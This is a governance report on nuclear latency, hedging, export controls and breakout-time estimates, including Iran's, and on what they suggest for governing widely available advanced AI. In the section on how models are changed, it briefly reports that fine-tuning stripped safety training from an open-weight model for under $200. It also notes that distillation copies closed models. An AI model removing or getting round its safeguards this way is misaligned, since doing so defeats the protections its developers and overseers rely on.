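# Lessons from latent nuclear capability for governing widely spread advanced AI

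## What do nuclear latency and the spread of advanced AI mean?

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), a study by Levite and Dalton for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts some thirty states that explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). South Africa built a handful and later dismantled them. Most of the others stopped or reversed their efforts, and some of them could still build a bomb fairly quickly if their governments chose to. Researchers use the term nuclear latency for the condition of a state that has no nuclear weapon but has technology and skills it could use to make one.

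The figure of thirty is rough. It includes states that wanted only the option of building a bomb, and Levite (2019) argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts often saw a desire for weapons where little or none existed. Even if we exclude many doubtful cases, far more states considered the bomb than built it.

Advanced AI now raises a related problem. A few companies train the most capable models, and within months other developers publish models of similar ability that anyone can download. Governments can reduce the danger through measures such as restricting chip sales or requiring tests before release, but many of these are easiest to use while only a few companies have the capability. Nuclear weapons were within reach of many governments for decades, and that history offers some evidence about what restrained them.

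### From latency to a weapon

Nuclear latency is a state's capability to build a nuclear weapon. Nuclear hedging is a government's deliberate effort to build or keep that option while holding back from making a weapon. A threshold state has taken the option close to its limit. Levite and Dalton define it as a state that could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. They also require that its leaders intend to reach the threshold, have a plan for going quickly from there to a weapon, and have some idea of how to use their position politically in the meantime.

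Levite and Dalton place these conditions on a scale from general technical capacity to a finished arsenal. All their times are rough estimates.

| Condition | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | General technical capacity, with no weapons programme | More than two years |
| Nuclear hedging | An option that it created on purpose and can reverse | More than six months |
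| Nuclear threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic weapon design and possible means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a first crude weapon, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Finished cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

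Levite and Dalton think a state has arguably passed the threshold once it has made the cores and the other components, even if nobody has put them together. People often describe such a state as "a screwdriver's turn away" from a bomb. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, when either could have assembled one in hours or days.

States move along the scale at an uneven pace. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not begin producing weapons components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa passed through the threshold rather quickly and in secret. The early stages are the hardest to interpret. Levite and Dalton compare them to the lower slopes of a mountain, where walkers mix with climbers bound for the summit. A country with a nuclear power industry may want only electricity, or it may want a bomb later, and its facilities can look much the same either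 way.

Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that a state builds up without any aim of building nuclear weapons, as a by-product of nuclear energy or of other military work. Most scholars use it for the capability whatever the aim, and this report does the same from here on, because the wider sense makes it easier to describe what a state can do without first settling what its leaders want. Japan, for example, has been able to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet there is little public evidence that it has active plans for one. It belongs near the threshold if judged by time, but at the bottom of the scale if judged by apparent intent.

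### Fissile material, the treaty and the inspectors

Every nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, so a state must raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. A first weapon takes only about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to a conservative estimate by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The plants that produce these materials are costly, specialised and comparatively easy to observe. A state also needs a warhead design, a means of delivery, trained forces and a strategy, but these are harder for outsiders to count. Analysts therefore usually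 measure a state's distance from the bomb by its breakout time, the estimated time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to do so.

The main legal barrier is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970. It is a bargain between two unequal groups of states. The recognised nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (Reuters, 2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, not to help other states acquire them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and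 get access to equipment and knowledge from the states that have them.

The treaty does not define what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon, and it lets members produce and stockpile weapons-usable material under inspection. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can reach the threshold while complying with the treaty, and that the negotiators understood this. Many governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an extreme emergency. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A threshold state may need as little as three months to build its first device, so the notice period gives other governments little time to react.

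This exit is still relevant. In September 2026 Western governments proposed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations under the treaty, which would be the first such report in twenty years, according to Reuters. Two months later Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

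IAEA safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state and compares it with the state's declarations. The agency then decides which checks that state requires, carries them out at nuclear sites and at headquarters, and publishes a conclusion. Safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through what the IAEA calls "early detection" of misuse, but inspectors cannot physically stop a government that has decided to build weapons.

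What the IAEA can conclude about a state depends on how much access the state has granted. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. An additional protocol, which is a separate agreement, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they have a better chance of finding undeclared material. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both agreements in force. It concluded for 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. In June 2026, after Iran had stopped cooperating, the EU told the agency's board in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* that inspectors could not verify the highly enriched uranium Iran had previously declared.

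The agency's mandate is also narrow, covering only nuclear material and the activities around it. Levite and Dalton point out that no international body has a formal mandate to check whether a state is designing warheads or preparing missiles to carry them. The system relies on fissile material being indispensable to weapons and hard to make unnoticed.

### How an AI model is made and changed

A modern AI model is a neural network whose abilities lie in its weights, an enormous set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly pass large amounts of text and other data through the network and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs, with skilled people needed to supply and combine them. Training compute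 is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so some governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer.

Using a trained model also takes compute, because each answer requires a new calculation with the weights, called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but millions of users together require a great deal. Sastry and colleagues found that running models already took up the majority of all AI compute in 2024. The amount needed depends on the model's size and how many copies are running.

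A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that favour closed frontier models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face among those that favour open ones. A model has near-frontier capability when it can do what frontier models could do some months earlier. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it.

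Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training them. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a small, chosen set of examples, usually with far less compute than the original run. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical records. Model protections are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to prevent misuse. Filters and account checks run on a company's own service, so they no longer apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Refusals are trained into the model, but fine-tuning can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute.

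Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which cheaply passes on part of the teacher's capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a leading model. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot directly advance the frontier and mainly helps developers who are behind. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully prevent others from copying its capability.

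### Four ways of having advanced AI

A government, company or criminal group can "have" advanced AI in quite different senses, and outsiders' remaining options for responding depend on which sense applies.

The weakest form of spread is use through a company's service, where the customer gets answers but the company keeps the model's weights. The company can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse or close the account, and its government may order it to cut off a whole country. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, worry that this dependence exposes critical sectors in Europe to export restrictions or a loss of access. The closest nuclear parallel is an ally that relies on American protection, because both receive a real benefit that another government can withdraw.

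A developer loses that control once other people hold the weights. Weights are a computer file, so anyone who has them can share a copy and still keep their own. A developer that regrets publishing them can delete its download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Someone who has the model file still needs chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines in order to run it at scale. These physical requirements limit how many copies can run at once. A small group might manage a few, while a large company or a state could run many thousands. Sastry and colleagues stress that a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas restricting access to a trained model is much more difficult.

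The most demanding form of AI capability is the ability to train a frontier model from scratch. It requires a large concentration of chips, along with the data, methods and experienced staff to use them. An organisation may have all of this without ever having trained one.

That last condition most resembles nuclear latency, because the means of production exist without the product. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have "AI latency", the capacity to build a good-enough model quickly in a crisis, and they cite Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest precedent. Their version is somewhat looser than the nuclear one because it also counts the skill of adapting open-weight models trained by others.

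Having a model's weights and enough hardware to run them most resembles having a finished weapon, because the holder has nothing left to produce and only has to decide what to do. Someone with the weights but too few chips is closer to Pakistan in the early 1990s, which reportedly kept its cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separate, although renting computers is much easier than assembling a bomb. The comparison is about possession, not destructive power. Unlike a warhead, which has one use, a model is mostly downloaded by people who want help with ordinary work.

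The nuclear scale also assumes that the ability to build comes before possession. That holds for a state that builds its own bomb, but someone can download an open-weight AI model without ever having been able to make one. A list of organisations able to train an advanced model, compiled the way analysts list latent nuclear states, would therefore leave out most of those who already have one.

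## Why did most states able to build the bomb stop short?

About two-thirds of the states with the means to make fissile material never built a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, searched for every plant that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium between 1939 and 2012, and found 241 in 31 countries. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons (the nine that have them today, plus South Africa). Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states with this latent capability, including the same ten.

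Officials in the early 1960s expected the bomb to spread much further than it did. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk, a secret study behind Kennedy's forecast named eight candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not, although all four were rich industrial countries.

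Researchers disagree about why these states stopped short. Some credit the governments that withheld nuclear technology, and others credit American threats. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks many programmes failed because political leaders ran them badly. Others think most governments decided they were better off without the bomb. These explanations are hard to test separately because the United States, the most active opponent of new nuclear powers, used so many tools at once. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms transfers, sanctions, civilian nuclear cooperation, treaties and sabotage among them.

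### Does latency lead to weapons?

In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, ten of the 31 latent states, or about one in three, went on to build a bomb. That ratio is a poor estimate of the chance that a latent state will build one, because many states built their plants when they already wanted weapons. All ten were among the 22 states that had at least one plant with a military purpose, and none of the nine states with purely civilian plants built a bomb.

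Even that comparison is weaker than it looks, because Fuhrmann and Tkach class a plant as military if it produced material for bombs. A state that made its own bomb could therefore hardly have ended up in the civilian group. They also count a state as latent if it has a single laboratory that separates small amounts of plutonium, a low bar that puts Yugoslavia on the same list as Japan.

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), lists 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to build a bomb. Only India had separated fissile material readily available when it began. States usually wanted the bomb first and made the material afterwards. This counts against the idea that governments drift into building weapons because they have the means, although a list of states that tried can't show how many others were tempted but held back.

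All such lists also depend on contested judgements about what governments wanted. An earlier dataset by Singh and Way lists Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990. Hymans removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and he moved Yugoslavia from exploring the bomb to pursuing it. His list omits Taiwan, which other scholars treat as a standard example of a weapons programme that American pressure stopped. With only 17 cases, a few such decisions can change the result.

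Shaw (2022) raises a different problem in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*. Narang, like most scholars in the field, studied only states that had considered nuclear weapons. His findings therefore can't explain why most governments never considered them, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology.

### Export controls and the Khan network

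India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting governments now had clear evidence that civilian sales could help a country build a bomb. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports.

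Foreign suppliers had leverage over latent states. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 27 of the 31 latent states had official foreign help with at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten countries that might be next, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since. Successful projects also became slower. Hymans calculates that those launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those launched later took about 17.

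The timing suggests that export controls do not explain all of this. The number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had already levelled off in the early 1970s, before the suppliers organised. The average of 17 years also rests on just three projects, which took five years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea. The United States made its threat of sanctions much more credible in the 1970s too. In *Roundtable XI-9* by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald points out that this overlapped with the export controls, which she thinks makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

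The controls also failed to stop some transfers of technology. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme around them, buying many parts from European firms. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

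Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well even against Khan. That seems fair for Libya, which began seeking a bomb in 1970 and gave up 33 years later. Designs and parts were of limited use to Libya because it had few engineers who could make them work. The claim is less fair for Pakistan, which got its bomb, or for Iran, whose enrichment programme began with Khan's centrifuges.

### American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

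South Korea began its weapons programme in 1970, the year the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an American division from the country. It later arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to hold up loans for South Korea's power reactors and then put the wider security relationship in question. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976. Hymans dates the end of the whole project to 1978.

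Taiwan twice gave in to pressure from the United States. It began planning to produce plutonium after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that it stop all work on reprocessing, and its government promised to, but some of the work quietly resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

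These successes were unusual. By Miller's count, sanctions stopped an active programme in only 3 of 22 cases. They failed against South Africa from 1975 to 1982, against Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and against North Korea from 2002 onwards.

Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions are an effective tool. A government that expects them, and would suffer badly from them, tends not to start a weapons programme. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated or very determined, so sanctions usually fail against them. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore makes the policy look less effective than it is. South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they had started before the US Congress passed its sanctions laws in the 1970s, and had not expected such a heavy penalty.

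The record of new nuclear weapons programmes fits this argument. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Miller also compared countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that those most dependent on the United States became less likely to seek the bomb once the threat of sanctions was credible. This held when he accounted for NPT membership.

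However, his measure of dependence has a weakness. It includes American military aid and American troops stationed in a country as well as trade. A state that scores highly has a lot to lose from sanctions, but it also tends to have American protection, and so has less need of its own bomb. It is therefore hard to tell from the statistics whether a government feared punishment or already felt safe.

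Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the collection by Saunders and colleagues, accepts that sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies have it too. Both superpowers would have lost influence and gained little, so they shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

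American pressure was also inconsistent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and largely stopped pressing it about its nuclear programme. Threats can also fail when the target sees no way to satisfy the people making them. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) argues that sanctions deter only governments that expect to escape them by holding back.

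### Programmes that failed from within

All seven of the bomb projects that Hymans dates to before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten launched since then have, even though the spread of knowledge should have made building a bomb easier. He blames the failures on poor management. A weapons project needs many scientists and technicians to do meticulous work for years, and they do it best when political leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, leaders can easily interfere, and many did.

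Iraq is his clearest case. According to Hibbs (2013), *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hussein Kamel, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, took over the programme in 1987 and abruptly switched enrichment methods. He also bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines. By the end of the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars, and its centrifuges had not accumulated any enriched uranium.

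Hymans contrasts this with China, where Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb but let Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, run the work as he saw fit. After India's test, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they never did. The country's nuclear energy programme had suffered for decades from poor organisation and the loss of scientists to the West.

Mismanagement helps explain why Iraq and Libya were still so far from a bomb after years of trying. It also suggests that outsiders who judge a country's progress by its equipment alone will often overestimate it. But mismanagement can't explain every failure on the list. South Korea's project ended under American pressure, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007. The explanation also applies only to governments that had decided to build a weapon, and many capable states never made that decision.

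### Keeping the option open

Levite argued in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) that many governments were neither pursuing the bomb nor giving it up. He called this strategy hedging and said scholars had overlooked it because they tended to sort governments into those two groups. He credited the hedgers' restraint mostly to the United States, which had created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo weapons or hold back their programmes. He also warned that some of these governments might change their minds.

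Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated hedging as one of four ways to approach the bomb. The others are sprinting for it openly, hiding the programme, and pursuing it under the protection of a great power that tolerates the effort. In his 2022 book he divided hedgers into three kinds, according to their security and their domestic politics.

A technical hedger faces no acute threat. It develops useful technology and leaves the decision about weapons for later, as Brazil did. An insurance hedger faces a serious threat but has a formal security guarantee from a great power, and it prepares in case the guarantee fails. Japan is the main example. A hard hedger faces a serious threat without such a guarantee, but its politicians can't agree to build a bomb. Narang puts Sweden, which was neutral in the Cold War, in this group.

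The scheme is useful because it predicts what would end each state's restraint. A new threat might lead a technical hedger to pursue the bomb, and a broken alliance might do the same for an insurance hedger. For a hard hedger, a change of opinion at home could be enough. The categories are less clear in practice. Narang classes Brazil as a technical hedger, but Hymans lists it among the states that made a dedicated effort to build a bomb, from 1978 to 1990.

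#### Japan

Japan's hedge has lasted for more than half a century. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) describes it as a combination of repeated American promises of nuclear protection and a civilian industry that could support a weapons programme if those promises failed. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had government lawyers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence. Eisaku Sato, a later prime minister, at first supported a Japanese bomb. In 1965, a few months after China's first nuclear test, he asked for and received an American pledge to deploy nuclear weapons against China if war broke out.

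Two years later Sato announced three principles under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, although in private he had called the principles "nonsense". Some historians suspect that his earlier support for a bomb was a way to extract promises from Washington.

Japan's government kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. In a 1969 study, the Foreign Ministry said that Japan would keep the economic and technical potential to make them whether or not it joined the NPT. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, after the United States had given it much more freedom to reprocess fuel. By 2013 it was the only state without nuclear weapons that had every stage of the fuel cycle.

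Japan clearly had the technology to build a bomb, and the American security guarantee is the most plausible explanation for why it did not. Japan re-examined its policy each time the region became more dangerous, and each time it accepted fresh American reassurance. But public opinion has also stayed strongly against nuclear weapons, and some defence officials doubted their military value. Takuya Kubo, a senior official in the early 1970s, thought that such a small and crowded country would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange. The guarantee has never lapsed, so nobody has seen what Japan would do without it. Even the three non-nuclear principles are now under discussion, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) has examined the risks and benefits of revisiting them.

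#### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina are the usual example of two rivals that stopped short of the bomb together. In the 1970s both had military governments, stayed outside the NPT, and were working towards uranium enrichment. According to Levite and Dalton, Brazil even dug two shafts for a nuclear test, then sealed them in 1990.

Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the countries created a joint agency to inspect their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The return of democracy probably helped, but it can't be the full explanation, because the cooperation began under military rule.

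Neither Brazil nor Argentina had much use for a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." If Hymans is right that Argentina never had a weapons project, part of the arms race the two countries ended was only suspected. Their agreements were still valuable because they let each country check that the other was not building a bomb.

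#### Security and norms

In a more general account based on security, Debs and Monteiro argue that a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing when the extra security is worth more than the cost of the programme, which requires a serious threat that no ally reliably protects it from. It has the opportunity when its enemies can't credibly threaten to destroy the programme first. Strong states usually need the bomb less, and the weak states without allies that need it most are also the easiest to attack.

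This explains why so few weak states have nuclear weapons, and why reliable allies matter so much. It is harder to apply to a state like Taiwan, which faces a much stronger China with less American support than it once had. Such a state could seek a bomb because it fears abandonment, or hold back because it fears an attack or American punishment.

Robichaud suspects that norms may matter more than guarantees, controls or threats. The NPT has 191 parties, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. These commitments may have changed what governments consider acceptable, and they let neighbours reassure one another. But their effect is hard to judge, because states with little interest in the bomb find it easiest to sign. Sato's private view of his own principles also shows that public commitments don't prove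 what leaders believe.

### How far did delay and choice each matter?

Export controls did not reliably stop governments determined to have the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea built theirs despite the controls, and South Africa did so quickly. The controls and bad management probably made many projects slower and more expensive, but nobody has a good estimate of how many years each added.

Delay was valuable because governments changed their minds. South Korea's programme ended before it had produced any plutonium for a bomb. Brazil's generals left office without using their test shafts, and Libya's leader eventually traded his programme for better relations with the West. Levite concludes that buying time should be the key part of policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Shaw, Narang reaches a similar view and adds that outsiders should use the time to weaken domestic support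 for a bomb.

Demand explains more of the outcome than supply does, at least among the states with the strongest industries. Japan, West Germany and Sweden could have built nuclear weapons without the suppliers' help but chose not to. Some other states did not choose freely. War ended Iraq's programme in 1991 while its leaders still wanted the bomb, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted.

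Even the voluntary decisions often depended on what other governments offered or threatened. For Japan and South Korea, the most important offer is still American protection. If either country came to doubt that protection, it could decide to build a bomb with the capability it already has.

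## How is a state's distance from a bomb measured?

To estimate breakout time, an analyst first needs a figure for how much fissile material is enough for a weapon. The IAEA's figure, called a significant quantity, is the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. About 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment contains that much uranium-235, as does about 42 kilograms at 60 per cent.

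Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is a figure for planning inspections, although many people take it for the least material that could make a bomb. Inspectors have to visit a plant often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically short of money already. Its limited budget is therefore one reason the official figure stays at 8 kilograms.

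The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn its material into finished metal parts. Highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take seven to ten days, and pure uranium compounds one to three weeks. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent would take three to twelve months, because the state would have to enrich it further. These are close to worst cases, since the agency assumes the state has already built the necessary plants and tested every other part of the weapon.

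### Iran's breakout time

The rest of the estimate depends on the state's stock of uranium, how far it has enriched that stock, and how fast its centrifuges work. Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units. They calculate the breakout time in days by dividing the work that remains by the work the centrifuges can do in a day.

Before its first nuclear deal with the major powers, in 2013, Iran was two to three months from having enough material for a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran had more than 10,000 working centrifuges and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent. The fuller deal of 2015 limited it to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model and to keeping 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, much too little for a bomb. US officials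 estimated that, under those limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a weapon.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By June 2020 estimates had fallen to between three and six months. Iran then installed better centrifuges and began enriching to 60 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who put the time at "as little as one week" in March 2022. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

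Uranium at 60 per cent is only days away from 90 per cent because enrichment has already removed most of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms. Natural uranium has 993 of them for every seven atoms of uranium-235. A graphic from the Washington Institute's *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (2023) shows how many remain at each stage. The table sets these counts beside estimates of the work already done, from NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) for 5 per cent, the Arms Control Association for 20 per cent, and *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) for 60 per cent.

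| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms left for every seven of uranium-235 | Work towards weapons grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | 993 | None |
| About 5% (power reactor fuel) | 133 | About 70% |
| 20% | 28 | About 90% |
| About 60% | 5 | About 99% |
| About 90% (weapons grade) | 1 | All |

Goldston worked this out for Iran's actual stock. Just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which had taken about 55,330 units of separative work to make. Enriching all of it to 90 per cent would take only 564 more units, or about 63 for each of the nine weapons it could supply. One linked group of 175 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges can do 912 units a year, or 2.5 a day, so it would take 25 days per weapon. Four such groups would take about six days, which fits the official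 estimate of less than a week.

### What breakout time leaves out

A state with enough fissile material still has to make a weapon from it. In 2015 US intelligence agencies thought this work would take Iran about a year. Iran could do it while enriching uranium, so the whole project would also have taken about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that making the weapon would still take about a year. Breakout time had fallen from a year to a week, but by these estimates Iran was hardly any closer to a finished weapon. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, gave a shorter figure of "several months" in 2023 without explaining it.

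The one-year estimate also covered only the plants Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Levite and Dalton call that route "sneak-out". They expect it to take longer than an open dash, but think it would be extremely difficult to estimate how much longer.

Levite and Dalton list five things a state must develop to reach the threshold, of which fissile material is only one. The state needs the people, knowledge and facilities to design a warhead and build it around the fissile core, which they call weaponisation. It needs a missile or aircraft that can carry the warhead to a target. Its armed forces must be able to protect, move and control the weapons, which takes training, procedures and reliable staff. The government also needs a strategy for holding the option in reserve, using it politically and moving quickly to production if it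 decides to. A state can be well ahead on some of these and behind on others. One with plenty of enriched uranium but no suitable missile might build a device within months and still be far from a weapon it could use.

Outsiders could in principle observe all five, but they routinely measure only fissile material, which is the main bottleneck and the easiest to count. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing can give off traces that instruments detect, whereas weaponisation can take place in small or scattered laboratories. Intelligence agencies have to assess what lies outside the IAEA's mandate, and they rarely publish their evidence.

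Breakout time can also change a lot while a government's plans stay the same. Iran's fell from a year to less than a week, yet in 2025 US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association concluded in 2020 that Iran was shortening its breakout time to pressure the other parties to the nuclear deal. It warned that people who treat the estimate as a countdown to a bomb may use it to justify a military strike.

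### How assessors go wrong

Scientists inside a programme know its progress better than anyone else, but they have usually never built a bomb. Levite and Dalton think these scientists may underestimate how hard it is to combine the parts, and may not know that a foreign government is sabotaging them. They may also mislead their own leaders. Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically possible. Leaders who rely on such promises may think they are much closer to a bomb than they are.

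Foreign experts mostly come from states that already have nuclear weapons, and they tend to judge other programmes by their own country's experience. That experience may be decades old, and a new nuclear state may accept a cruder or less reliable weapon. The experts may also overestimate the damage done by sabotage they know about. Their political leaders may then exaggerate or play down the findings to suit other aims.

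At the end of the Second World War, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

American analysts later became more accurate. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller checked close to 200 US assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. Most of the errors came in the late 1950s, and he thinks the analysts improved by learning from them. This is encouraging, because intentions are harder to observe than enrichment plants. But the analysts were judging many countries that never built a bomb, and a good average is weak evidence of how well they would judge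 one government that was hiding its work.

### Inspection after Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but it also ran a large undeclared weapons programme. Inspectors largely missed it until 1991, after the Gulf War. According to the IAEA, Iraq, and North Korea soon afterwards, showed that safeguards worked well for material a state had declared but were poorly suited to finding anything it had not declared.

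In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, under which inspectors would check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 it therefore adopted the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text for the additional protocols that states can choose to accept. A state that accepts one must declare much more of its nuclear-related work.

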